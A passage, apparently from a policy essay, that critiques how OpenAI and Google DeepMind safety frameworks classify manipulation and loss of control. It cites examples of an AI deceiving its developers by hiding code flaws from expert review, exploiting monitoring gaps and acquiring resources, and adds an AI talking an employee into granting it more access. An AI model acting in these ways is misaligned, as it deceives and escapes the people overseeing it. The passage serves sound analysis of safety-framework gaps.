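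That remedy would not work once an operator has given a dangerous AI access to the outside world. A single approval can be instantaneous and irreversible, so it could meet the criterion that a propaganda campaign does not. Yet both companies define manipulation mainly as something people do to other people with a model's help. Google DeepMind classifies it as misuse, and OpenAI's definition gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

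Other parts of the companies' frameworks cover AI that works against its own developers. OpenAI's levels for loss of control mention a model's ability to deceive, with examples that include hiding flaws in code so that they survive expert review, exploiting gaps in monitoring and acquiring resources. None of the examples describes a model talking an employee into giving it more access. They are only illustrations, and OpenAI may well think "deceive" covers this case. But an assessor who relied on those examples would be working from an incomplete list, like the students with the shortened fault tree.
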